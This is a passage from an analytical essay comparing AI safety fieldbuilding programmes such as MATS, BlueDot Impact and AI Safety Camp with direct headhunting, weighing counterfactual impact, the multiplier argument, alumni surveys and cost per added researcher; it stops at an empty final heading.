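# Fieldbuilding and direct recruiting in AI safety: how to compare their impact

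## Training people for the field and placing them in jobs: the two routes

AI safety is the field of research, policy and other work that aims to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. It includes engineers who test new AI models for dangerous abilities, researchers who look for ways to keep AI under human control, and policy specialists who advise governments. They work at independent nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and on safety teams at the companies that build the models.

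The field is small. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that it grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. Such estimates count the staff of organisations known for safety work and leave out academics who do the same work in ordinary computer science departments, so the true number is probably higher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people working on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

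There are two ways to add talent to AI safety. Fieldbuilding, which some funders call capacity-building, brings people into the field or develops them through courses, fellowships, career advice, events and student groups. Direct placement finds a suitable person for a particular job at a particular organisation and moves them into it. Unlike recruiters, fieldbuilders usually don't know what job will result from their work with someone. Both routes differ from direct work, which is the research or policy work itself.

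### From a course to a job

Suppose a software engineer at an insurance company has grown worried about AI but has never done research on it. She begins with an online course from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, which is the first step Aaron Gertler of 80,000 Hours suggests to newcomers. The course teaches her the main arguments and some vocabulary, and introduces her to other people considering a move into AI safety.

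Next she looks for a fellowship, in which newcomers are funded to work under an experienced mentor for some months. She may have to wait for one. In *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, Larkin (2026) lists programmes that accept career-changers and notes that they recruit once or twice a year, with short application windows. Most don't require a PhD, but competition can be fierce. According to 80,000 Hours, one round of a policy fellowship at IAPS, a think tank, drew thousands of applications.

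She wins a place at MATS, one of the best-known research fellowships, in the cohort running from 19 January to 10 April 2027 in Berkeley and London. MATS offers each fellow $6,400 a month, housing, meals and travel, plus a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on the technical tracks (MATS, 2026). A mentor from an established organisation guides her project. If the project goes well, she can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS's *Summer 2026* reports that roughly 80% of applicants in recent cohorts received one. Then she applies for jobs, perhaps at her mentor's organisation.

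She reaches the job market about seven months after the application deadline in September 2026, or roughly fourteen to twenty months after it if she gets an extension. She does some useful research along the way, so part of her contribution comes before then.

### From a vacancy to a person

Suppose a hiring manager at an organisation that tests AI models needs an engineer to build and maintain its testing software. His advertisement has brought in plenty of applications, but none from anyone with the right experience, so he asks 80,000 Hours for names. The nonprofit searches for candidates and passes their names to him. It calls this service sourcing, but the ordinary word is headhunting.

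80,000 Hours (2025) describes how a search works. The manager fills in a form about the person they want. A system built on a large language model draws up a list of candidates, a staff member checks it, and the manager receives it within one or two business days. A search used to take 2 to 5 hours of staff time and can now take as little as five minutes.

The list includes an engineer who has run large testing systems for years and never saw the advertisement. 80,000 Hours does not pitch the job to candidates or help assess them, so the manager, or a recruiter on his staff, has to write to the engineer, persuade her to talk and interview her. If she accepts the job, she can start after her notice period.

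In this example, nobody trained the engineer. This route works only when the searcher can find someone who already has the skills and is willing to move. If no such person exists, a better search won't help, and somebody has to train one.

### Who does this work

MATS has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, with more than 100 mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. Stanford students started it as a part-time project. In 2026 it moved to three fellowships a year and added a track for people who want to found organisations or do fieldbuilding themselves (MATS, 2026). BlueDot Impact works at an earlier stage and on a larger scale. According to 80,000 Hours, its courses have reached more than 7,000 people with a team of seven.

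Asya Bergal, who makes fieldbuilding grants at the funder Coefficient Giving, describes two other organisations. Kairos runs SPAR, a remote programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, and funds and advises university groups. Constellation is a research centre in Berkeley that houses several safety organisations and has run its own fellowships, including the Astra Fellowship. The university groups, such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, hold reading groups and retreats for students. They can bring in many people, but they can also collapse quickly when a good organiser leaves.

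80,000 Hours reports that Kairos and Constellation estimate about 2,000 people will go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and around 300 through fellowships for other kinds of work. The field had a little over a thousand full-time workers in 2025. Some people take more than one fellowship, so the number of new entrants is likely lower, but the field would still have to grow extremely fast to employ them all. This is part of why the number of people trained is a poor measure of what the training achieved.

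Direct placement has fewer dedicated institutions, because much of it happens inside employers. Coefficient Giving, for instance, advertised in 2026 for several in-house recruiters, including headhunting specialists, and it pays $5,000 to anyone whose referral leads to a hire. Outside services, such as the one at 80,000 Hours, search for candidates on behalf of many employers. Job boards are the least hands-on form, since they list vacancies and leave people to apply on their own. The 80,000 Hours board published about 5,500 vacancies in 2024, across AI and several other causes. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found a job, volunteer project or grant through the board that year, and thinks the true total could be up to three times as high.

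The two routes overlap. 80,000 Hours, for example, runs headhunting searches and also held 1,317 career-advice calls in 2024. The two activities help each other. Years of giving advice leave a searcher with more candidates to consider, and 80,000 Hours says it restarted its headhunting in 2023, after a pause, partly because it had come to know the careers of many more people.

Selective fellowships train people but also do some of the work of recruiters. Their staff screen many applicants, and their mentors, who often come from organisations with vacancies, then watch the selected fellows work for three months. Bergal describes a student named Adam who joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety group, met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research at one of the group's retreats, did MATS at Redwood and has worked there since. It is hard to say where Adam's training stopped and Redwood's recruitment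 began. Bergal also describes Marius, who took part in MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, so the fellowship helped to create an employer with vacancies for recruiters to fill.

### How much money goes into it

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. Bergal reports that the funder's capacity-building team had 11 staff, who made up a third of its AI grantmaking capacity, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. MATS, Constellation, BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours are among the team's biggest grantees. The team covers global catastrophic risks in general but now focuses mostly on AI.

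Later figures exist only for a broader category. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) combines technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and gives the following commitments:

| Year | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion |

August 2026 alone accounted for $352 million, slightly more than all of 2025. Fieldbuilding money has probably grown too, but scaling up the fieldbuilding team's $150 million in the same proportion would be a mistake, because some of the rise comes from very large research grants, such as $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution. For comparison, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a total of just over $1 billion for all its causes in 2025, including global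 health and farm animal welfare.

Other funders are smaller but growing. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), whose numbers are often best guesses, estimates that Longview Philanthropy gave $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give $350 million in 2026. It projects another $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. These totals cover all AI safety grants and count some money twice because funders give to one another.

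Spending on direct placement is much harder to track, partly because employers pay their recruiters out of general budgets. 80,000 Hours spent about $10.4 million in 2024 across all its programmes, of which headhunting was only one. So fieldbuilding very likely receives many times more philanthropic money than headhunting. That could mean funders have judged fieldbuilding a better use of money, or just that searches cost little and the number of vacancies is limited.

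### What would have happened anyway

MATS states that 75% of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This high share is good evidence that MATS picks people who stay in the field, but it doesn't show how many of them would be doing the same work if MATS had turned them down.

The missing quantity is counterfactual impact: the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action. Suppose ten graduates of a course take AI safety jobs, and seven of them would have taken such jobs without it. The course has added three people to the field. Suppose also that one of those three beat a runner-up who would have done the job equally well. Her employer is no better off for the course, and the gain to employers comes down to two hires. (The runner-up may go on to do something else useful, which would put some of the value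 back.)

80,000 Hours applies the first part of this reasoning to BlueDot Impact. Nearly 1,000 people reached by BlueDot's courses now have full-time AI safety roles. If the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to join the field, 80,000 Hours argues, that is equivalent to being responsible for nearly 100 careers. The estimate depends on the 10%, which is an assumption chosen to look modest. At 2% the answer would be about 20 careers, and at 30% about 300. 80,000 Hours adds that a full account would have to include alumni who take roles later, alumni who leave the field, and the work of course facilitators who are not on BlueDot's staff.

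Any claimed success, whether it comes from a course or a headhunter, therefore has to pass two questions:

- Would this person have come anyway?
- Would the job have been filled as well by someone else?

The impact of both fieldbuilding and recruiting depends on what the person would have done otherwise and who else would have filled the job. An engineer on a headhunter's list might have seen the advertisement a week later and applied by herself, and a fellowship graduate might have taken a post from someone just as good. The answers are also matters of degree. A programme may bring a career change forward by two years without causing it, and an employer may lose a little or a great deal by hiring its second choice.

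Even a success that passes both questions takes time and money, and the two routes appear to use them very differently. A fellowship takes months of a fellow's time and many hours of a mentor's. A headhunting search may take five minutes of staff time, but the hiring manager still has to read the list, write to people and interview them, and most of the people on the list won't be hired. Comparing the total number of people each route has placed would favour the larger programme. A fair comparison would measure value per hour of skilled work, or per dollar, and count everyone's hours.

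Programmes can rank differently when compared by the staff hours they use instead of the dollars they spend. In its May 2026 call for new grantmakers, Coefficient Giving (2026) said that its biggest bottleneck was people, not funding, and that each grantmaker was responsible for an average of more than $10 million a year in grants. This is one employer describing itself in a job advertisement. But if other employers are also shorter of people than of money, a programme that costs little may still take up a lot of senior researchers' scarce time, and an employer with money to spare might sensibly pay a recruiter a good deal to save those researchers a few hours.

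## The multiplier argument and its premises

In the usual argument for fieldbuilding, a person can spend some time either doing AI safety research or persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of it. Asya Bergal makes this comparison in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) and concludes that recruiting the friend is most likely better, because it almost doubles what the first person achieves in their lifetime. Fieldbuilders call this the multiplier effect.

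Suppose both people have 30 working years ahead of them, and persuading the friend takes the first person one year. She then does 29 years of direct work and the friend does 30, for a total of 59 years instead of 30, which is almost double. Trying to persuade the friend can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. She gives up one year of direct work for a chance at 30 years of the friend's, so she breaks even if her effort raises the friend's chance of switching by 1 in 30, or about 3 percentage points.

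That margin shrinks quickly under less favorable assumptions. If the friend would be only a third as productive, the year has to raise the chance of switching by 10 percentage points. If AI is also moving so fast that only the next six years of work matter much, the year has to raise that chance by 50 points.

Bergal calls this the naive case and says that it depends on how good your own direct work would have been and on how easily you can convince people as talented as you. It also takes for granted that direct work on AI safety does good. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

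- The recruit is about as able as the person who recruits them.
- A modest effort can change someone's career.
- The fieldbuilder's own direct work would not have been exceptional.
- The recruit's work does good.

### How able the recruits are

In the example, the friend is assumed to be equally talented. Real programmes recruit strangers by the hundred, and the evidence on their ability is mostly impressions. *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* includes an exchange about this between Kidd, who co-leads MATS, and John Wentworth, a researcher who has mentored there. Wentworth thought that PIBBSS, a smaller fellowship, had the most competent participants of the programmes he knew. He suspected that MATS took more middling researchers because more of its projects were in the easier areas of the field. He judged competence by how smart people seemed when he talked to them or watched them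 present.

Kidd disagreed. He pointed out that a comparison of averages sets PIBBSS's latest cohort of 12 fellows against MATS's 90, and that several PIBBSS people had also done MATS. He added that many MATS applicants get the maximum score on both its coding test and its general aptitude test. This is some evidence of a high minimum level of ability, but tests with so many perfect scores can't separate the very good from the exceptional, which was the distinction Wentworth cared about.

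Quality may also fall as programmes grow. Lermen, in *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, compared the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts and guessed that quality had gone down slightly, with fewer very impressive people in the eighth but also fewer very weak ones. *AI safety undervalues founders* dismisses the broader worry about dilution, arguing that funders and more advanced programmes such as MATS can keep their standards high. That would protect the quality of the people who end up in jobs, but someone would have to read the extra applications, and the people best able to judge them are often senior researchers with little time.

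The premise doesn't have to hold exactly. Over a 30-year career, even a fairly ordinary recruit would do enough work to justify a good deal of a fieldbuilder's time. The premise matters much more if a few exceptional people produce most of the field's results, because a programme's value then depends on whether it finds one or two of them, and you can infer very little from the number of graduates.

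One commenter under Bergal's post compares recruits with AI systems instead of with other people. The commenter guesses that about half of those who take up AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best models at AI research. For that reason, the commenter would put less effort into the early stages of recruitment. Others reply that newcomers can use the models to learn faster, and that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand the risks, not from research. The commenter concedes that the argument applies much less to policy and communications. If the guess is right, someone recruited by a good researcher may still be useful, but perhaps in a different job from the one the researcher intended.

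### Whether a modest effort can change a career

Most of Bergal's evidence concerns this premise. Two surveys that her team ran in 2020 and 2023 are part of why she believes that deliberate attempts to influence people's careers can achieve a lot, despite the role of chance.

Each survey went to a few hundred people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to do so. They included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and fieldbuilding organisations, and promising people early in their careers. One question asked for the four most important influences on their current career path. It was open-ended, and some respondents wrote "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". The team then sorted the answers into categories by hand.

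Bergal gives results only for 2023, when 60% of the 329 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. The table shows the four most common answers and some others. EA Global and EAGx are conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an early and influential writer on AI risk, and LessWrong is a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place.

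| Influence named in the top four, 2023 | Share of respondents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| LessWrong | 4% | 12 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |

The figure for MATS is probably low because the answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022, when MATS was just starting. Bergal warns against treating the table as a guide to what works best now.

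She also cautions that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through fieldbuilding organisations, which would tend to raise the share who credit fieldbuilding. She adds that respondents knew a funder of fieldbuilding was running the survey, which may have brought its grantees to mind. The team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data.

A bigger problem would remain even with a perfect sample of the field. The team surveyed only people who had entered the field or were likely to, so the 60%, like MATS's employment figure, can't show how many would have entered anyway. If 60 out of 100 people name a programme, the programmes might have added ten people or fifty, depending on how many of the 60 would otherwise have entered through a book or a friend. To tell these cases apart, you need data on people outside the sample, such as similar people whom no programme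 reached.

The survey also leaves out most of the people who attended a university group for a term and then went into unrelated careers. Eighty-two respondents credited a university group, but 500 students could have attended those groups, or 50,000. Without that number, we can't calculate a success rate or a cost per career. The survey is therefore decent evidence that programmes influence careers, but weak evidence that they do so cheaply.

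A place in someone's top four also doesn't show how much credit a programme deserves. If every respondent listed four influences, they listed 1,316 in total, and university groups made up about 6% of these. The group may have been essential for some respondents, while any one of the four influences might have been enough for others. 80,000 Hours cites the survey to support the stronger claim that AI safety would not have grown nearly as much without active fieldbuilding. This may well be true, but the 60% figure doesn't establish it, and 80,000 Hours has a stake in the question because it was the second most common answer.

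Bergal also collected career histories from nine people, and says that she cherry-picked them to some extent. They are most useful for showing what "modest effort" might mean. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance. In his second year at university he had a call with 80,000 Hours, which persuaded him that he could explore AI safety without being certain about it and put him in touch with people in the field. The call took only modest effort, but Nanda had been reading about these ideas since he was 14, had been to a summer programme and had made friends in a university group. After the call he did three internships before taking a job at Anthropic. Each step took little effort from whoever provided it, but the whole sequence took much more than the call.

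How much skill fieldbuilding requires depends on its form. In Bergal's experience, a few pieces of writing or video have enormous influence and most reach hardly anyone, but courses and events can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good. She speculates that meeting others at a similar point in their careers leads people to take seriously a change they had only read about online. If so, competent organisers can do useful fieldbuilding without exceptional talent, which makes the premise easier to satisfy.

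### What the fieldbuilder gives up

The multiplier argument looks strongest when the fieldbuilder would otherwise have done unremarkable direct work. Bergal thinks many marginal hires at the larger safety organisations could found a fieldbuilding organisation, or help set its strategy as early employees, and would do more good that way. A marginal hire is someone the organisation would not have hired if it had had slightly fewer vacancies. Her examples of employers include Apollo, Redwood, RAND, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams.

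"Marginal" here refers to the people whose direct work the field could most easily spare, particularly if the employer had a good second choice for the job. The claim doesn't extend to the field's best researchers, whose own work might be worth more than that of several recruits.

Bergal says she has no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work, and that people could make a variety of plausible cases. Her view comes partly from her experience at Coefficient Giving, where she began in 2021 by dividing her time between grants for technical research and grants for fieldbuilding. She later moved to fieldbuilding full-time because she thought that team was several times as impactful, perhaps ten times. She now sees much better opportunities in technical grants than there were in 2021, so the gap has presumably narrowed. She was also comparing two sets of grants, so her estimate doesn't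 translate directly to one person's choice between two jobs.

She wrote the post to encourage people to do this work, and her team funds a great deal of it. She also chose the people whose endorsements she printed alongside the post. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, would move a decent number of people from research and policy into fieldbuilding. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, agrees that people underrate fieldbuilding but makes a milder recommendation, that researchers spend more of their time helping with it while continuing their research.

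Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, was even more guarded when Bergal put her claim to him. He didn't know how many of these hires could found or lead a fieldbuilding organisation, but he thought any who could should strongly consider it. He described MATS and Redwood as following two philosophies for getting more technical safety research done. MATS trains people who mostly go on to work elsewhere, while Redwood does research with its own staff. He found it very unclear which had worked better. He thought MATS was "at the very least competitive", and said that events had discredited any rule of thumb that would have kept people from working on it early.

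This is good evidence that fieldbuilding can match direct work, especially since it comes from the head of a research organisation. But MATS is one of the field's biggest successes, so the founder of a new programme should expect to do worse, just as the founder of a new research group should expect to do worse than Redwood.

If the opportunities are as good as Bergal thinks, personal drawbacks may partly explain why more people haven't taken them. *Building the field of AI safety* lists lower median pay than in technical roles, few obvious ways in, and experience that counts for relatively little outside AI safety. One commenter on Bergal's post suggests that funders insure people they would like to see try fieldbuilding, by paying them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they fail and can't find another decent job. The commenter expects that few people would claim much, because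 most could return to their old line of work. If such worries keep people away, good opportunities could easily be going unused.

The multiplier argument can't apply to everyone, however, because if every recruit became a fieldbuilder, nobody would do any research. Fieldbuilding also relies on direct work to provide mentors for fellows and material for courses. Bergal notes that direct work can also attract people by showing that there is something important to do. So the case for one more fieldbuilder depends on how many the field already has.

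### Recruiters multiply too

Bergal's comparison of fieldbuilding with direct work leaves out direct placement, but the same arithmetic applies to it. If a headhunter spends ten hours finding an engineer for a safety organisation, and the engineer spends the rest of her career in the field as a result, those few hours have also produced decades of work. If the multiplier argument is sound, it is a reason to think that both fieldbuilding and direct placement can beat direct work, but not a reason to favour one over the other.

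Bergal's post even includes some direct placement. She advertises for a chief executive for Constellation and early staff for Kairos, and offers calls of at least 15 minutes to as many as 20 people who are unsure about applying. Twenty 15-minute calls would take her five hours. If one of them led Constellation to hire a much better chief executive than it otherwise would have, those five hours would have a huge impact without any training.

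However, a successful fieldbuilder can often take credit for bringing someone into the field, while many headhunting searches move people who already work on AI safety. In those cases, the gain is only the difference in value between their new job and their old one, plus any effect on the employer they left. But a headhunter's successful candidate fills a job that an employer needed filled, while many people who take a course never get such a job. The multiplier argument doesn't establish which of these differences matters more.

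### Whether the recruits' work does good

Fieldbuilding makes things worse if the work it multiplies is harmful. The main fear is that it supplies people for capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful and could bring dangerous ones sooner. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) accepted this as a real and important concern, along with two other criticisms of rapid growth: that programmes produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs, and that they fill the field with naive or overly deferential views.

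In the LessWrong comments under Bergal's post, one commenter gives a sharper version, arguing that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of efforts to build a community concerned with existential risk. The commenter isn't sure that these companies should count as results of fieldbuilding, but says that if they do, fieldbuilding has probably done much more harm than good so far.

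Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, finds this conclusion plausible but not obvious. He argues that anyone who counts the harms so broadly has to count the benefits just as broadly. The same community has a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and people now draw on its ideas when deciding what to do. Habryka thinks this may outweigh the harm from speeding up AI. Another participant agrees, and expects that without the community the world would have faced the same risks with less understanding and gained little useful time.

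This question probably can't be settled, because the answer depends on how far back you trace the causes of a company and on whether someone else would soon have founded a similar one. It also has limited bearing on whether to fund a course today. So much money and talent now flow into AI for other reasons that a few more graduates can't speed up its development as much as the founding of a leading company might have.

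Habryka thinks fieldbuilding is too mixed for a single verdict, with some of it predictably very good for the world and some predictably very bad. By his rough test, bad programmes mostly send people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, while good programmes put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. He calls this the best short version he has, and doesn't name programmes on either side. His own organisation, which runs a discussion forum, would presumably count as good under this test.

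In the same discussion under Bergal's post, a commenter from MATS reports that, based on its career data, about eight alumni work in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. Another commenter cites an earlier MATS alumni survey in which 49% were working on alignment or control and 1.4% on capabilities, a much more favourable ratio of about 35 to 1. That ratio leaves out the 29% who were doing alignment research independently.

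The earlier figure is very fragile. Kidd explained in a correction that MATS first published 7% for capabilities, then reduced it to 1% after removing two alumni outside the report's scope. Two more people in capabilities work had answered too late to count. Including them would have made the count 3 out of 74, though he thought this would mislead because several other alumni had also answered late. The 1.4% was therefore a single person out of 72. With three people instead of one, the ratio falls from 35 to 1 to about 12 to 1, not far from the more recent 8 to 1.

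One way to judge the harm of sending one person in nine into capabilities work is to look at the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. A commenter under Bergal's post gives an example with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from ten to one to seven to one. The commenter from MATS goes further and guesses that one additional safety researcher of median ability makes up for about 100 additional capabilities researchers, but also considers 10 a reasonable figure.

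These calculations assume that the balance between the two groups is what matters. In the example, safety research grows by 50% and capabilities research by 5%, and someone who cares mainly about having more time might still dislike the trade. But a programme with a record of eight to one would do net harm only if each capabilities job did more harm than eight safety jobs did good. Some alumni would also have taken capabilities jobs anyway, so those jobs shouldn't count against the programme. On this evidence, I think a critic of MATS needs to find fault with the safety jobs.

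*A rocket interpretability analogy* argues that commercial incentives steer idealistic people towards kinds of safety work that also help companies build better products, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A commenter under Bergal's post makes the related point that methods for keeping today's models under control might speed up AI development and then fail on much more capable systems. If these criticisms are right, some of the eight belong on the other side of the ratio. Counting job titles can't settle this objection, because it concerns what the work leads to.

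Bergal acknowledges that fieldbuilders can also do harm by misrepresenting important ideas to the public, putting off people who would have been sympathetic, or giving influence to people who make the field worse. She mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud, on the negative side of the record, but her best guess is that the record is still very positive overall. She also suggests judging each fieldbuilding intervention separately, so that even someone sceptical of most fieldbuilding could support some of it.

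Recruits also give up other work. Another commenter asks why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless, or a career in public health, should switch to AI safety, and reports meeting dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to do so. One reply mentions two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. Two good outcomes don't show that switching is usually right. But the simple multiplier does leave out the value of the work a recruit gives up, since the friend in the example appears to have had nothing valuable to do before.

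Direct placement has one clear advantage, which is that a recruiter can choose the destination and turn down a vacancy that looks harmful, while a course has to let its graduates apply wherever they like. The difference isn't absolute, because selective fellowships influence where people go through their choice of mentors and projects, and an engineer placed at a nonprofit can leave for an AI company two years later.

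Choosing where a recruit works also helps only if that employer does good, and people in the field disagree about which employers do. Bergal includes Anthropic's safety teams among the places where people do valuable direct work, so a headhunter who shared her view would count a hire there as a success. The same hire could well be a mistake by Habryka's test, because it puts someone inside a company whose business is building more powerful AI.

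## What graduates say about whether they would have come anyway

Most programmes that try to find out whether their graduates would have entered AI safety anyway do so by asking them. They want to measure the attribution share, the fraction of a programme's successful graduates who would not have entered the field without it. They usually publish a placement rate instead, which is the fraction of all graduates who now work in the field.

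Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 graduates work in AI safety, and 60 of those 80 would have done so anyway. The placement rate is 80%. The programme added the other 20 people, so its attribution share is 20/80, or 25%. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 people added per graduate.

Suppose another programme places only 30 of its 100 graduates, but 24 of those would otherwise have stayed in their old careers. Its attribution share is 80%, and it added more people than the first programme despite its lower placement rate. If both cost $10,000 per participant, the first costs less per placement ($12,500 against about $33,000) but more per person added ($50,000 against about $42,000). A programme can also raise its placement rate without doing more good, by admitting people who had already decided to join the field.

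### What MATS alumni reported

In 2024 MATS published a survey of alumni from its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) answered. Of these, 78% were doing alignment work, whether in a job, in an internship or independently.

That placement rate is uncertain because more than half of the alumni didn't answer. The response rate implies about 157 alumni in total, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 who didn't answer worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. MATS's more recent figure of 75% for everyone who took part before 2026 suggests that the true rate was nearer the top of this range, though the two figures use somewhat different categories.

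The published results don't include a question about whether respondents would be in the field without MATS. The closest one concerns publications, and by coincidence the answer is also 78%, so the two figures are easy to confuse. This second 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. (It presumably means 78% of those who had a publication, since only 68% of respondents had published alignment research.)

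MATS pooled the answers "possibly" and "probably", although they mean very different things. If "possibly" stands for a 30% chance and "probably" for a 75% chance, MATS could have been responsible for between 23% and 59% of the publications. Even if a paper exists because of MATS, we can infer little about MATS's effect on its author's career, since the author might have joined a safety organisation anyway without writing it.

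The questions about jobs have a similar weakness. Just over half of respondents had got past the first round of interviews for a job, and only 8% said MATS had contributed nothing to their progress. Almost any good programme would do well on this question, because a fellowship can help someone get a job they would have got without it.

Some answers are hard to interpret. A founder of PRISM Eval, a new alignment organisation, said both that MATS had brought its founding forward by more than six months and that it possibly would not have been founded otherwise. Someone who organised two conferences said that they probably would not have happened without MATS, that MATS sped them up by less than six months, and that it sped them up by more than six months. These people may have been uncertain, but their answers are difficult to turn into an attribution share.

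In a smaller follow-up, MATS contacted the 36 people in its 2024 extension programme about five months after it ended, and 18 replied. Of these, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 17% (three people) were unemployed. One respondent had joined a safety organisation and thought this "probably only happened because of MATS". A third of respondents were doing independent research, which counts as working in the field but doesn't fill a vacancy at any employer.

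The newest data comes from a survey in the third quarter of 2025, which MATS analysed in 2026. It had 123 respondents, but the analysis doesn't include a response rate. A table covering 106 of them shows 83% to 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while the range in the accompanying text is 50% to 80% or more. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to take part, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

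The 2025 survey also asked how the programme had helped. Thirty-two people named research or technical skills, 30 named a stronger CV, 24 named professional connections and 21 named a reference from their mentor. These answers are useful to MATS for deciding what to improve, but they don't show what these people would have done without the help.

### Comparing graduates with their earlier plans

A programme can learn more if it knows what plans people had before they arrived. In *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), BlueDot Impact reviewed the application forms for one of its courses, for which it had received 450 applications and made 342 offers. Judging by applicants' CVs and stated plans, 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety.

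Two years later, BlueDot searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs, and sent a survey. It counted 123 people working roughly full-time on AI safety. Excluding the original 18 leaves 105 newcomers, about 31% of everyone who received an offer.

In their applications, 85 of these 105 people had already said they wanted to work in AI safety, and they had tentative plans for getting there. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. BlueDot compared their old plans with their later actions and survey answers, and concluded that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. This is BlueDot's own judgement, not a count of graduates who credited the course.

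If BlueDot is right about all 20, the attribution share is 19%, so the 10% that 80,000 Hours assumed for BlueDot's courses looks reasonable, if a little cautious. BlueDot put the cost at roughly £440 per student, so each added person cost about £7,500, or about £12,500 if only 12 of the 20 needed the course.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. ChatGPT came out between the applications and the follow-up, and AI risk became much more prominent, so some of the 20 might have changed their plans anyway. But BlueDot claimed only to have sped up the other 85, and people often abandon tentative career plans. If a quarter of those 85 would have gone into other work without the course, it added another 21 people and the estimate roughly doubles. BlueDot also had no reliable record of who attended in 2022, so some of the 123 may have hardly taken the course.

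AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme in which teams work on a research project for a few weeks, paid outsiders to assess it. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, looked up the careers of 101 people from three of the camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something since, not counting their camp project and its follow-ups. Holton then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left 8 people who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

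Prior research experience is a rough guide to what someone would have done without the camp. A person with none might have been determined for years to work on AI safety, while an experienced machine learning researcher might never have considered it before the camp. But using prior experience at least covers people who would have ignored a survey.

Holton and Yagudin also ran a survey, and 24 people responded, about a tenth of all participants. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them but that they were already heading that way. Seventeen of the 24 were working on AI safety, at least as a side project.

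These studies imply the following attribution shares:

| Study | Counted as successes | Attributed to the programme | Implied attribution share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, 2022 course | 105 who entered the field after applying | 20 | 19% |
| Holton and Yagudin, career histories | 21 who first published after the camp | 8 | 38% |
| Holton and Yagudin, survey | 17 working on AI safety at least part of the time | 4 | 24% |
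| MATS, 2024 survey | 56 in alignment work | No published figure | Unknown |

We can't use the table to rank the programmes, because a first publication is a much easier goal than a full-time job. But it suggests that most successful graduates of the two introductory programmes would probably have entered the field anyway. Holton had expected this to be true of virtually all the camp's participants and was surprised to find several clear exceptions.

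### What one added researcher costs

To get from these shares to a cost, Holton estimated that between 5% and 10% of the camp's participants became researchers because of it. The organisers had proposed annual budgets of between $60,000 and $300,000, for roughly 100 participants. The arithmetic gives:

| | 10 added researchers a year | 5 added researchers a year |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 budget | $6,000 each | $12,000 each |
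| $300,000 budget | $30,000 each | $60,000 each |

The headline figure of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from the two middle values. Holton was only 70% confident in the range of 5% to 10%, and the true figure could be much more extreme. The cost per researcher could be as low as about $2,900 if all 21 people who first published after the camp did so because of it, or as high as about $188,000 if this was true of only the four survey respondents, out of all 249 participants.

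Even a precise figure would leave out the quality of the new researchers, which Holton and Yagudin did not try to measure, and the cost of supporting them afterwards. The assessment compares the cost of producing a researcher, which it rounds to $40,000, with the roughly $80,000 a year needed to fund an existing one, and tentatively favours producing new researchers. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that this treats the two as alternatives, when a funder can't pay for good independent researchers unless someone has trained them.

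The assessors also had ties to the camp. Both of Arb Research's directors had taken part in it, and the organisers paid $10,000 for the work and commented on a draft. One of the directors, Gavin Leech, appears in the assessment as an example of a typical researcher the camp produced. Holton did the investigation independently, and the assessment discloses all this, but it is less of an outside view than it appears.

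### Who answers, and how much credit they give

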